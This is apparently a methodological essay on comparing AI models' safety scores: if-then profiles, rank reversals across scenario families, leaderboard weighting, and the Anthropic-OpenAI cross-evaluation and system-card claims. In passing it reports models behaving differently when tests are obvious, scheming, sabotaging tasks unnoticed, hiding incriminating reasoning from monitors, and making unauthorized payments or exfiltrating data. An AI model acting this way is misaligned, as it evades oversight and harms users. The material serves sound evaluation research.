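To find out, a tester could put the same request in an obviously artificial setting and in a realistic one. If recognising a test causes the reversal, the models that recognised the artificial setting should have the largest drop in scores in the realistic one. That result would not be conclusive, because a change of format can alter a model's behaviour for other reasons, as it altered models' preferences in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*. Obvious tests may also resemble the examples used in safety training,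 in which case gaps in that training would lead to the same reversal.

### If-then profiles

Mischel and Shoda argued that a person's if-then profile, the way their behaviour changes from one situation to another, can be as characteristic of them as their average behaviour. Suppose one child becomes aggressive when an adult warns him, and another when a peer approaches him in a friendly way. Which child is more aggressive depends on the situation, and if both profiles last, the children will change rank again when those situations recur.

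The main evidence comes from the summer-camp study that Shoda, Mischel and Wright published in 1994. The children were aged 7 to 13. According to a Macmillan textbook figure, *Situation-specific profiles of verbal aggression for two children*, they had emotional disturbances, so the results may not apply to children in general. The five situations were teasing or provocation by a peer, a friendly approach by a peer, praise from an adult, a warning from an adult, and time out from the group's activity.

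For each type of behaviour, the researchers standardised the scores within each situation, so that 0 was the group's average and 1 was one standard deviation above it. They split each child's encounters with each situation into two samples, drew up a profile from each sample, and correlated the two profiles across situations. Standardising removes the main effect of situation, and a correlation ignores the child's average level, so only interaction and noise are left. If there were only noise, the correlations would average zero.

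| Average correlation between a child's two profiles | All five situations | Three unpleasant situations |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal aggression | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Compliance | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Whining | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Prosocial talk | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Physical aggression | – | 0.32 |

All of these figures are significant except those for whining and prosocial talk in the three unpleasant situations (teasing, warnings and time out). Physical aggression has no figure for all five situations because the children almost never showed any when an adult praised them. Verbal aggression and compliance had profiles about as stable over the three unpleasant situations as over all five, so the stability wasn't just due to some children reacting badly to anything unpleasant.

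Child 9's verbal aggression was more than two standard deviations above average when an adult gave a warning, but below average when a peer made a friendly approach. Child 28 was most aggressive after friendly approaches and not especially aggressive after warnings. The correlation between each child's two profiles was 0.89 for child 9 and 0.49 for child 28.

Mischel and Shoda also reanalysed observations of 63 college students in situations that called for conscientiousness, such as classes and the library. Profiles correlated at nearly 0.5 from one set of occasions to another among students who considered themselves consistent, but the correlation was negligible among the rest. A group average can therefore hide people who have no stable pattern, and the same could be true of models.

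### Two objections to profiles

Profiles can be unreliable. A correlation of 0.19 means that only about a fifth of the variance in a profile recurred in the second sample. The children may have had no strong pattern of prosocial talk, or the observers may have seen too few occasions to measure it. Single correlations are also weak evidence, because correlations between unrelated profiles over five situations have a standard deviation of 0.5. The averages over many children are therefore the main evidence for lasting profiles, rather than the 0.89 for child 9.

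Profiles may also recur because everyone has roughly the same one. *How are personality trait and profile agreement related?* distinguishes a profile's normativeness (its similarity to the average profile) from its distinctiveness (how far each score lies above or below the average). Shoda, Mischel and Wright dealt with the shared pattern by standardising scores within each situation. Without that step, profiles can look highly stable even when no model has a pattern of its own. Suppose every model follows the same pattern over a set of scenario families, with a standard deviation of 20 points, and the only other variation is noise with a standard deviation of 5 points. Each model's profile will then correlate with its own repeat at 400/(400 + 25), or 0.94.

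### The same test for models

To check whether the pattern is stable, a tester could choose 12 scenario families and write two sets of new scenarios, each covering all 12. The tester runs every model on both sets with the same judge, software and system prompt. Within each set, the tester standardises the scores in each family, then subtracts each model's average over the families. The resulting scores are the model's profile, and the tester correlates its profile from one set with its profile from the other. The second set needs new scenarios because reusing the first set would show only that a model gives consistent results on the same scenarios.

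Standardising also removes the effect of unequal spread, which subtracting the main effects does not. In the earlier example, three models score 90, 80 and 70 in one family and 80, 50 and 20 in another. Subtracting the main effects leaves the best model with remainders of −10 and +10, which could recur exactly in every new set even though the models never change rank. If the scores are standardised first, all the remainders are zero.

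The number of families matters because correlations over only a few points can be high by chance. With three families, unrelated profiles correlate above 0.97 about 8% of the time. With 12, they correlate above 0.50 only about 5% of the time.

The number of prompts limits how high the correlation can go. Suppose a model's true remainders have a standard deviation of 5 points and its pass rates are around 70%. Even a perfectly stable pattern would then give a correlation of only about 0.54 with 100 prompts per family in each set, and about 0.83 with 400.

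A high correlation shows that a model's overall pattern lasts, but a buyer may care about one reversal between two models. To show that this reversal lasts, the tester has to find that the same model ranks higher in each scenario in both sets.

After a version update, the tester repeats the procedure on the new version with another set of fresh scenarios, then correlates the old profile with the new one. The averages and spreads used for standardising should come from the same comparison models as before, because otherwise an update to one of those models could change the profile. If the old version's profile correlates at 0.8 with its own repeat and at 0.75 with the new version's profile, the pattern has largely survived. If the correlation with the new version is only 0.2, most of the pattern has gone. A reversal that comes from thresholds could also disappear without a version update if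 a developer changes the system prompt.

### Studies that come close

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your LLM, Your Style*, ran something close to the first part of this test. They wrote 3,200 scenarios, each offering a choice between two reasonable ways of acting, to measure 20 behavioural patterns such as organisation, obedience and financial risk. The scenarios covered four kinds of interaction: choosing for oneself, giving everyday advice, advising on a task and carrying out a task. Within each kind, they split the scenarios into halves and compared each model's profile over the 20 patterns between the halves, finding an average correlation of 0.933.

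The halves contained different scenarios, as the test requires. But each profile lists how often a model chose each way of acting, so patterns common to all models would raise the correlation, as in the example that gave 0.94. The profiles also compare 20 behaviours within one kind of interaction, whereas an if-then profile follows one behaviour across different situations.

Liu and colleagues also correlated each model's profile between kinds of interaction. The correlation averaged 0.76 across nine models, with a range from 0.37 to 0.97. Profiles were most alike between the two kinds of advice (0.89) and less alike between choosing for oneself and the task scenarios (0.63). A profile measured when a model advises a user may therefore poorly predict what the model does as an agent.

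*Machine individuality* (2026) removes the main effects from 74.9 million ratings that ten open-weight models gave to more than 100,000 words on 14 scales. The part of a rating specific to the combination of model and word accounted for 16.9% of the variance on average, ranging from 4.8% to 34.0% across scales. Each model's peculiarities on 13 of the scales also predicted its peculiarities on the remaining one. This is good evidence that models have lasting patterns of their own, but the predictions concerned the same words on a new scale, and rating words is very different from refusing requests.

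The agent records collected by Zhao and colleagues provide indirect evidence about behaviour. After the researchers subtracted the average effect of each task, 61 features were repeatable within a task (reliability of at least 0.70) but failed the consistency test (average correlation between tasks below 0.30). If the spread of scores is similar in every task, at least 70% of the variance in these scores is repeatable and less than 30% is common to different tasks. The rest of the repeatable variance, more than 40% of the total, is an interaction between model and task. Some of it may come from the software that ran the agents, because both halves of a model's runs on a task could involve the same programs.

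Shao and colleagues could identify a model from its questionnaire answers when they repeated the questionnaires, but they used the same questions each time.

No published study appears to have run the whole test, including the repeat after an update, on refusals or honesty. A shared product name doesn't guarantee that a profile will carry over. In Shao and colleagues' questionnaires, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had nearly identical profiles, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite differed clearly, including on conscientiousness and moral disengagement.

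## What reversals do to averages and leaderboards

A model that does at least as well as another in every scenario family can't fall behind it in any weighted average of the families. If each model beats the other in some families, either can come out ahead, depending on the weights. The order of such a pair on a leaderboard therefore depends partly on choices the leaderboard's designers made.

### Dominance and threshold weights

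Model A dominates model B if A scores at least as well in every family and better in at least one. Let d₁ to dₖ be A's leads over B in k families, negative where B is ahead. The weights w₁ to wₖ are zero or more and add up to 1. A's lead in the weighted average is then

w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₖdₖ

If A dominates B, none of these terms is negative, so A can't fall behind. The models can tie, but only if all the weight is on families where their scores are equal. Conversely, suppose A never falls behind, whatever the weights. Putting all the weight on the first family makes A's lead equal to d₁, so d₁ can't be negative, and the same is true for every other family. A therefore dominates B unless the models tie on every family.

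If models A and B change rank between scenario families, either can have the higher average if all the weight goes to a family it wins. A real leaderboard would give every family some weight, but the same model still leads if the other weights are small enough.

In the earlier example, model A refused 98% of plain requests and 80% of disguised ones, while model C refused 90% and 85%. If plain requests have weight w in the average, A's lead is 8w − 5(1 − w) percentage points, which is positive only when w is above 5/13, or about 38.5%. With equal weights, A leads 89% to 87.5%. If 70% of the harmful requests a company receives are disguised, C leads 86.5% to 85.4%.

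A disagreement about weights changes the choice of model only when the weights fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Someone who gives plain requests 45% of the weight and someone who gives them 80% should both choose A, but someone who gives them 30% should not.

In the largest reversal in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, GPT-5.2 leads Llama 4 by an average of 18 points on the three multiple-choice benchmarks but trails it by about 27 on over-refusal. GPT-5.2 has the higher weighted average if over-refusal gets less than about 40% of the weight and the three benchmarks split the rest equally.

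Dominance, where one model leads another in every family, becomes rarer as a leaderboard covers more families. Suppose there are k families, scores are normally distributed, and any two families have a correlation of 0.5. After standardising, A's lead over B in each family is the sum of a common part and a part specific to that family, all independent and with the same distribution. A leads everywhere if the common part, with its sign reversed, is smaller than all k specific parts. Each of these k + 1 quantities is equally likely to be the smallest, so A dominates with probability 1/(k + 1). The same is true of B, so the chance that either model dominates is 2/(k + 1). That is 67% with two families, 33% with five and 18% with ten.

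### Mean score, standardised score and average rank

Even with equal weights, there are several ways to combine the scores. The next table applies four rules to the direct-use scores of the five models that completed all four benchmarks in *Safety Under Scaffolding*. The standardised scores use the five models' average and standard deviation on each benchmark.

| | Mean score | Mean standardised score | Average rank | Lowest score |
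|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.9 | 1.22 | 1.00 | 49.0 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 70.7 | −0.28 | 3.75 | 32.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.2 | −0.02 | 2.75 | 42.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 67.9 | −0.32 | 3.75 | 34.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 63.5 | −0.60 | 3.75 | 11.0 |

Opus ranks first under every rule because it dominates the other four models. None of these rules can rank a model below one that it dominates, so the choice of rule can change the order only within pairs that cross.

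Mistral is ahead of GPT-5.2 on mean score but behind it on average rank. GPT-5.2 leads by 4, 7 and 10 points on the multiple-choice benchmarks and trails by 23 on over-refusal. The mean score reflects the size of each gap, so the one large loss slightly outweighs the three smaller wins and leaves Mistral about half a point ahead. That lead may not be real, because the over-refusal scores are accurate only to about one point. Average rank largely ignores the size of the gaps and puts GPT-5.2 a full place ahead.

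Standardising also favours GPT-5.2, because it weights each benchmark in inverse proportion to its spread. The models' scores have a standard deviation of 2.7 points on BBQ and 14.4 on sycophancy, so a point on BBQ counts about five times as much as a point on sycophancy. That may be right if small differences in bias matter a great deal, but it may also magnify noise on a test that all the models nearly pass.

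Some leaderboards rank models by mean win rate, which is the share of other models that a model beats, averaged over families. Without ties, this gives the same order as average rank, because a model ranked third of five always beats two of the other four.

Stanford's HELM project (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) at first ranked models on its leaderboards by mean win rate. *HELM Capabilities* (Xu, Mai and Liang, 2025) explains that a new leaderboard uses the mean score instead, because a model's win rate depends on which other models are in the table and small changes in scores can reverse ranks. The new leaderboard covered 22 models and five tests, and Gemini 2.0 Flash came first with a mean of 0.679, ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 0.674. Gemini led mainly because of its high score in mathematics, and other models had the best scores on the other four tests. Scoring 0.025 lower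 on any one test would have erased its overall lead.

### How a third model can flip two others

Suppose model X beats model Y in three families and Y beats X in two. X's average rank is 1.4 and Y's is 1.6, so X is ahead. The tester then adds model Z, which comes last in the three families X wins and between Y and X in the other two. X's average rank is now 1.8 and Y's is still 1.6, so Y is ahead.

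| | Three families | Two families | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 1st | 3rd | 1.8 |
| Model Y | 2nd | 1st | 1.6 |
| Model Z | 3rd | 2nd | 2.6 |

Including Z has put Y ahead of X, although neither model's scores have changed. Z is last overall, so a reader might overlook this effect.

In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in HELM's data on MMLU, a knowledge test with 57 subjects. For one subject, high school world history, they ranked the 15 most accurate models on accuracy, speed and output length, then averaged each model's ranks. Claude 3 Opus was third and GPT-3.5 fifth. After they added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15, GPT-3.5 rose to fourth and Claude 3 Opus fell to fifth. Such flips were possible in 44 of the 57 subjects. These ranks cover three measures on one subject instead of several scenario families, but the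 arithmetic is the same.

Standardised scores have the same weakness, because adding or removing a model changes the spread. In the example with plain and disguised requests, A is ahead of C on standardised scores when B is the third model. If we replace B with a model that refuses 50% of plain requests and 82% of disguised ones, C moves ahead of A.

A tester can avoid the problem by comparing two models at a time and ranking the one that wins more families higher. Other models then can't affect the result of each comparison, but the comparisons may not produce a ranking. Suppose the models rank X, Y, Z in one family, Y, Z, X in a second and Z, X, Y in a third. Then X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each by two families to one. Gordienko and colleagues found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects when they searched over sets of three measures.

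The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that, with three or more models to rank, no method of combining rankings can meet all four of these conditions: it always produces a consistent ranking, it puts model A above model B whenever every family does, it compares A and B without regard to other models, and it doesn't simply copy one family's ranking. The theorem doesn't apply to mean scores, because they use the size of the gaps between models, but the tester then has to decide whether 5 points on one test should count the same as 5 points on another.

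### Diversity and stability

Zhang and Hardt (2024) gave an early general account of this problem for AI in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*. They measured a benchmark's diversity, meaning how much the order of the models differs from task to task, as 1 minus Kendall's W. They also measured its sensitivity, meaning how far the overall ranking can move after a change that doesn't alter the order of the models within any task.

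For benchmarks that use mean scores, Zhang and Hardt replaced some of a task's correct answers with random ones. On average, this shrinks every gap between models' scores on the task by the same proportion, so it has the same effect as giving the task less weight. They were in effect searching for the weights that would reorder the models most, and they allowed a task's weight to fall to 1% of the largest weight or less.

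On the Open LLM Leaderboard, which had six very different tasks and a diversity of 0.82, 54% of the pairs among 100 models could be reversed. On GLUE, which had nine more similar language tasks and a diversity of 0.16, only 11% could be reversed. Diversity and sensitivity had a correlation of 0.96 across benchmarks of this type.

Some of that relationship is bound to occur, because no weights can reverse a pair of models that every task ranks in the same order. The 54% shows how much freedom a designer has to change rankings by choosing weights. But sensitivity is a worst case found by searching, so the figure doesn't mean that half of all pairs would reverse under weights that anyone would choose.

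For benchmarks that use win rates, Zhang and Hardt ranked the top fifth of the models and then added weaker ones. On one set of image-generation tests, this reversed the order of 40% of the pairs of top models, although the correlation with diversity was lower, at 0.61.

Developers can also try to move their own models up. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculated how many of MMLU's 57 subjects a developer would have to train a model on to bring it to the top. A typical model would need 16 subjects if models were ranked by mean score and 44.5 if they were ranked by mean win rate. Very large gains in a few subjects can raise a model's mean score enough to make up for being behind in the rest, but its win rate rises only when it overtakes other models in each subject. The calculation assumes that training on a subject gives a perfect score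 there and does no harm elsewhere, which makes rigging look easier than it is. The result is still a good argument for the win rate, to be weighed against Xu and colleagues' reasons for abandoning it.

### The case for averaging

Averages are still much more reliable than single observations. Seymour Epstein argued this about people in 1979. *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency* (Diener and Larsen, 1984) reports that he showed, for several kinds of response, that reliability rises as researchers average over more occasions. Many passing influences affect how someone behaves on one occasion, and they tend to cancel out over many occasions.

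The Spearman-Brown formula, which appeared earlier as the generalizability coefficient without error, gives the size of the gain. If scores in any two scenario families have a correlation of r, an average over k families has a reliability of

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Averaging over more families makes the differences that are specific to each family cancel out, just as averaging over occasions does with passing influences.

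However, someone choosing a model for one purpose wants to know how well the average predicts the models' order in a single family. For a new family of the same general kind, the correlation between its scores and the average is √(rR). As the number of families grows, R approaches 1 and the correlation approaches its upper limit, √r. The table uses Mischel's figure of 0.30 for r and converts the correlations to reversal rates with the earlier formula.

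| Families in the average | Reliability R | Pairs reversed between two such averages | Pairs reversed between the average and one new family |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 40% | 40% |
| 5 | 0.68 | 26% | 35% |
| 10 | 0.81 | 20% | 34% |
| 20 | 0.90 | 15% | 33% |
| 50 | 0.96 | 10% | 32% |

Increasing the number of families from five to 50 reduces reversals between averages from 26% to 10%, but reduces reversals in a single new family only from 35% to 32%. Even a perfectly reliable average would misorder about 32% of pairs in a new family. The average is therefore a good guide for a company that will use a model in a wide range of situations, but a poor guide if the company will use it in only one.

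Averages can also hide the difference a buyer cares about. The strict model in the previous section refused 93% of harmful requests and answered 69% of harmless ones, while the lenient model refused 69% and answered 93%. Both average 81%. Adding more families of these two kinds, in equal numbers, would make the tie more certain but wouldn't help anyone choose between the models.

Average rankings can be steady within a narrow field, as *DashArena* (2026) shows. It ranks eight models on 120 tasks that ask for an interactive data dashboard, with a language model judging pairs of results. Three ways of combining the judgments gave exactly the same order. Rankings from random sets of 25 tasks had an average Kendall's tau of 0.81 with the full ranking, so about 10% of model pairs were in the opposite order. With 100 tasks, tau was 0.945 and fewer than 3% of pairs were reversed, but this overstates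 the ranking's stability because any 100 of the 120 tasks make up most of the full set. Leaving out one topic at a time was a better check. It never reversed more than about two of the 28 pairs, though all the topics still involved dashboards.

Safety tests cover more varied behaviour. *Safety Under Scaffolding* reports a coefficient of 0.251, which was so uncertain that the paper concludes a single composite score can't support a decision about whether to deploy a model.

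### Reporting ranks that cross

When models change rank between scenarios, a tester can choose to report only the rankings that dominance guarantees. This gives a partial order, which leaves some pairs unranked. For the five models above, it puts Opus ahead of the other four but doesn't rank those four against each other, so it settles four of the ten pairs. These rankings hold however the scenarios are weighted, but a 1-point reversal leaves a pair unranked just as a 27-point one does. Chance reversals also hide true dominance. The tester could rank more pairs by ignoring reversals that might be noise, but with small samples some of those rankings would be wrong.

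A table of scores by family keeps the most information. Readers can apply their own weights, and the tester can add threshold weights for the closest competitors. But a table doesn't give a single answer, and readers who scan a large one will find many reversals due to chance.

Intervals for ranks show how uncertain a position is, but their meaning depends on what the tester resamples. Resampling only the prompts shows how much the ranks depend on the particular prompts used. Resampling the families as well shows how much the ranks depend on the choice of tests. If we draw four benchmarks at random, with repeats allowed, from the four in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, GPT-5.2 has a higher mean than Mistral in 47% of draws. Opus comes first in every draw because it dominates. With so few families, the resampled sets can't represent kinds of behaviour that nobody tested. An interval also doesn't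 show why a rank varies, so a reader who sees that GPT-5.2 could be second or fifth won't learn that over-refusal is the reason.

The share of families won is easy to understand, but it ignores the size of each win or loss. GPT-5.2 beats Mistral in three of four families but loses the fourth, over-refusal, by 23 points. The share also depends on how the tester divides the scenarios. If the tester split over-refusal into three families and Mistral led in each, the models would tie with three families each.

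Someone worried about serious failures may prefer to rank models by their worst family. In the table of five models, every model's lowest score is on sycophancy, so this rule ignores the other three benchmarks. A low score may only mean that a test is hard. Using each model's worst rank avoids that problem, but it would put DeepSeek second because it is never last, even though it is never better than third. Ranking by worst family is most useful when the tester has set a minimum acceptable score for each family, so that a low score means the same thing in all of them.

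All these formats assume that readers want the same behaviour and disagree at most about weights. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) considers users who want different things, such as short answers or warm ones. If the largest group's favourites fill the top three places, someone from a smaller group who tries only those three may not find a suitable model. The paper draws on the principle that any large group with similar preferences should be fairly represented in the result. A similar approach for safety tests would be to list the best model for each of several uses, although readers would learn little from the list about the models that came second.

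### How safety leaderboards combine categories

Safety leaderboards differ in how much they combine into a single score. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) ranked 24 models by the unweighted mean of five benchmarks and also published the results for each one. Three of the five contain only harmful requests or attempts to draw out harmful behaviour. The fourth, BBQ, tests for social bias, and the fifth, XSTest, mixes safe and unsafe prompts to catch models that refuse too much.

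These equal weights favour models that refuse readily. If the strict and lenient models scored the same on BBQ and about the same on XSTest, the strict model's 24-point lead on the other three would put it about 14 points ahead overall, even though both models recognise harm equally well.

The choice of harmful requests matters too. Kaiyom and colleagues also ran nine models on a version of HarmBench with added text designed to defeat their safeguards. Seven of the 36 pairs, or 19%, changed order between the two versions. The largest reversals involved GPT-4o mini:

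| Safety score (%) | HarmBench | With attack text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 91.3 | 62.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.8 | 60.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 84.9 | 76.5 |

In a weighted average of the two versions, Claude 3 Haiku beats GPT-4o mini only if the ordinary version has more than 69% of the weight. For GPT-4 Turbo, the threshold is 77%. All three models are old, but the same calculation would work for current ones.

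Kaiyom and colleagues state that HELM Safety can't designate models as safe, because it doesn't cover all risks. They also warned that high top scores might mean the tests were becoming too easy. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page, which uses later HELM Safety results for 81 models, now marks XSTest as saturated. In a plain mean, a saturated benchmark barely affects the order, because models score so similarly on it. HELM Safety's balance may therefore have shifted further towards refusal, though nobody changed the weights. HELM went into maintenance mode on June 1, 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*.

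Enkrypt AI's *LLM Safety Leaderboard* averages the percentage of successful attacks over risks such as bias, harmful content, toxicity, insecure code, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It converts this average to a rating by subtracting 0.08 from 5 for each percentage point. If these five risks count equally, a model that fails 25% of the time on each gets a rating of 3, and so does a model that fails 85% of the time on weapons and 10% of the time on each of the others.

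Other leaderboards show more detail. *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2025) scores 20 models in each of ten safety domains, with overall means from 52.4% to 86.2%. Microsoft has separate leaderboards for different kinds of risk and splits HarmBench into standard harmful behaviour, harmful behaviour in context, and copyright violations. One of its leaderboards measures how well a model detects toxic content, which is a different skill from refusing to produce it. With separate rankings, a model's strength in detection can't offset a weakness in refusal, but buyers who need both have to decide how to weight them.

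## What the claim that one model is safer than another can mean

"Model A is safer than model B" can mean that A is safer in every scenario family tested, safer on average for a stated mix of families, safer in one named family, or safer in its worst family than B is in B's worst family. Some of these claims can be true while others are false. In the first table of invented scores, B is safer on false-premise questions, so A is not safer in every family. But A is safer on an equally weighted average, on harmful requests and on agent tasks, and its worst family score is better than B's (66 against 51).

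### Four claims and what would refute them

| Claim | Data that support it | Finding that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| A is safer in every family tested | Scores for both models in every family, with a lead for A in each that is larger than noise | One family in which B is truly level or ahead |
| A is safer on average for a stated mix | Scores in every family, and a record of how often each kind of scenario occurs | A corrected score or a new record of use that puts B ahead |
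| A is safer in a named family | Scores on many different scenarios from that family | B ahead on new scenarios from that family |
| A is less bad in its worst family | Scores in every family, on a scale that means the same in each | One family in which A scores below B's lowest score |

The every-family claim implies the other three. It implies the worst-family claim because B scores even lower than A in the family where A does worst. The every-family claim is also the hardest to establish, since A's lead has to be larger than noise in each family separately. Suppose A's true lead is 2.5 standard errors in each of five families. Each lead has an 80% chance of passing the 1.64 threshold, but all five pass only 34% of the time. A critic needs to find only one family where B leads, but checking five families raises the chance of finding such a lead through noise. Raising the critic's threshold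 to 2.33 allows for that.

A reversal doesn't refute the claim that one model is safer on average. If the other two families share the rest of the mix equally, B overtakes A with the invented scores only when false-premise questions make up more than 78% of the mix.

The named-family claim is the narrowest, and results from other families can't count against it. The worst-family claim relies on the lowest of several observed scores, which is usually low partly by chance, and more so when there are many families or few prompts. Comparisons should therefore test both models on the same families with similar numbers of prompts.

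### The usual inference, premise by premise

People choosing a model often reason like this:

1. A scored higher overall than B.
2. The tested mix resembles the intended use.
3. The order holds in scenarios that nobody tested.
4. So A is the safer choice.

A crossover doesn't affect the premise about overall scores, which concerns only the test results. But the premise that the order holds elsewhere fails, at least as a general rule, because the order already differs between two tested families. The buyer now needs a specific reason to think that the untested scenarios are like those where A led. The argument also depends much more on the premise about the mix, since a different mix can put B ahead.

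An ordinal interaction is consistent with all three premises. If A leads in every tested family, the buyer doesn't need the premise about the mix, because A leads in any mix of those families. The mix affects only the size of A's advantage, which matters to a buyer who would have to pay more for A.

Leading in every tested family is still only evidence about the next family. Suppose, as in the earlier calculation of how often one model dominates another, that any two families correlate at 0.5. Then, before any testing, the share of families in which A leads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. If A leads in s of k tested families, the chance that it leads in a new one is

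(s + 1) / (k + 2)

With four families, the formula gives 83% if A led in all of them, 67% if it led in three and 50% if it led in two. With nine families, it gives 91% if A led in all of them. The formula ignores noise and the size of the leads. It also assumes that the new family is broadly the same kind as the old ones, so a chatbot test with nine families may reveal little about agents.

The inference also relies on the unstated premise that all failures are equally harmful. A could fail less often than B, but its failures could be much worse. And even if A is safer than B, it may not be safe enough to use.

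### When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their in-house safety tests on each other's public models, after relaxing some of the external filters that would normally block such tests. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's results, and OpenAI (2025) published its own on the same day. The tests covered Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies have since replaced these models several times, so the results are now useful as an example but not as advice.

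The table compares o3, which generally did best of OpenAI's four models, with each Claude model. It shows which did better, according to the company that ran the test.

| Family | Tester | o3 or Opus 4 | o3 or Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Anthropic | o3 | o3 |
| Cooperation with misuse | Anthropic | o3 | about equal |
| Unnecessary refusals | Anthropic | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
| Ability to sabotage a task unnoticed | Anthropic | o3 | o3 |
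| Users contradicting the system prompt | OpenAI | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
| Jailbreaks (prompts that try to defeat safety training) | OpenAI | o3 | o3 |
| False statements about people | OpenAI | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
| Scheming | OpenAI | o3 | about equal |

The claim that "OpenAI's models are safer than Anthropic's" would have had no definite meaning, because neither developer's model was safer in every family and the order also depended on which OpenAI model was compared. On misuse, o3 was more cautious than Opus 4, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more permissive than either Claude model.

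Some of these differences may come from the tests rather than the models. Bowman and colleagues ran the Claude models without extended reasoning in their main audit, while OpenAI usually turned it on. In one of OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Sonnet 4 without reasoning easily beat Opus 4 with it, so a reversal between an Anthropic test and an OpenAI test could come from the change in Claude's configuration. After checking responses by hand, OpenAI also concluded that grading errors explained most of its models' lead on the main jailbreak test, so the two companies' models may be tied there.

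The way each company chose its scenarios could also favour the other's models. OpenAI's testers found the prompts for the system-prompt test by attacking OpenAI's own models, then replayed them to Claude. Claude may have had different weaknesses that nobody was looking for. Likewise, Anthropic designed its blackmail scenarios around faults it already knew Claude had. A company that wants to improve its models has good reason to write tests they fail, but such tests are a poor basis for comparing those models with another company's.

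The best evidence for a crossover comes from Anthropic's audit, which used the same 250 starting prompts and the same judge for every model. Sonnet 4 was more sycophantic than o3, but o3 refused inappropriately in about 4% of conversations, against less than 1% for Sonnet 4. With roughly 1,250 conversations per model, that gap is at least 4.8 standard errors if the conversations are independent, or about 2.2 if repeat conversations from the same starting prompt add no information. The difference in refusals is therefore probably real, though Bowman and colleagues stress that such refusals were rare for every model.

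Their main finding was that o3 and o4-mini were "aligned as well or better than our own models overall". This is a claim about an average, but they don't state the weights behind it. They describe the set of starting prompts as fairly arbitrary and warn that the absolute scores aren't meaningful. The missing weights matter most for o4-mini, which they also describe as worse on many measures, including misuse. Both statements can be true if o4-mini did well enough on other measures, but a reader can't check that without the weights.

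A second audit shows that even a named-family claim can be fragile. A different automated auditor ran 50 times on each model, looking for any concerning behaviour, mostly in short exchanges. A judge rated the severity of each harmful response from 0 to 10. Most of what the auditor found was misuse, yet o3 no longer did better than the Claude models. The auditor, the format and the scoring had all changed, so we can't tell which removed o3's lead.

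OpenAI's scheming test raises the same problem on a smaller scale. OpenAI ran each model 100 times in each of 13 simulated environments and averaged the model's scheming rates. A model that schemes every time in one environment and never in the other 12 averages 7.7%, and so does a model that schemes 7.7% of the time in all 13, even though the first model's worst rate is far higher. Because outliers could dominate the average, OpenAI also counted the environments in which each model's rate was zero, below 5% and below 50%.

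VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* presented the exercise as a way to help businesses choose the models that work best for them. The results could support such choices only roughly, and only for named families. OpenAI warned against making sweeping claims from the results, and Bowman and colleagues said exact comparisons between the companies' models were not a priority.

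Other comparisons across developers have followed, including *Safety Under Scaffolding*. Anthropic has described a much larger project, in which researchers wrote more than 300,000 scenarios that force a model to choose between competing principles. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded very differently to many of them. Models that differ this much could easily change rank between scenarios, but a difference in how two models resolve a dilemma doesn't establish which is safer. Most published comparisons are still between a developer's new model and its own older ones.

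### How developers word their comparisons

Developers publish these comparisons in system cards, the safety documents that accompany a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mainly compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, compares them with several earlier Claude models. The table groups some statements from these cards under the four claims.

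| Statement | Claim |
|---|---|
| Astra was "on par with or better than" Sol in all safety evaluations | Every family |
| Astra is a "Pareto improvement" in handling unsafe requests and answering harmless ones | Every family, where there are only two |
| Astra is "better aligned" than Sol | Average, with no stated mix |
| Astra received about 53% fewer serious misalignment flags in simulated coding work at OpenAI | Average, with a stated mix |
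| Astra is more robust than Sol to prompt injection (instructions hidden in material the model reads) | Named family |
| Mythos 5.1 is slightly worse than Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour | Average, over one audit's scenarios |
| Mythos 5.1 is less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it finished a task | Named family |
| Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models | Named family, in favour of the older models |

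None of these statements compares the models' worst families.

"Pareto improvement" is a useful claim because it rules out the possibility that Astra simply refuses more readily. The broader claim about all safety evaluations depends on what counts as a safety evaluation. OpenAI also reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol because it is less likely to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. Sol is therefore ahead in this family of evaluations for a company that relies on reading that reasoning to catch misbehaviour.

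One of OpenAI's tests gives good support for an every-family claim. OpenAI put models in realistic workplace software and counted how often they did something unintended, such as making an unauthorized payment. It ran the test with and without giving the models a policy on when to ask the user for confirmation.

| Misaligned outcomes (%, lower is better) | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
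|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, without policy | 19.7 | 13.5 | 18.8 | 3.4 |
| Overall, with policy | 7.2 | 5.7 | 8.0 | 3.0 |
| Data exfiltration, without policy | 15.4 | 9.6 | 14.1 | 4.3 |
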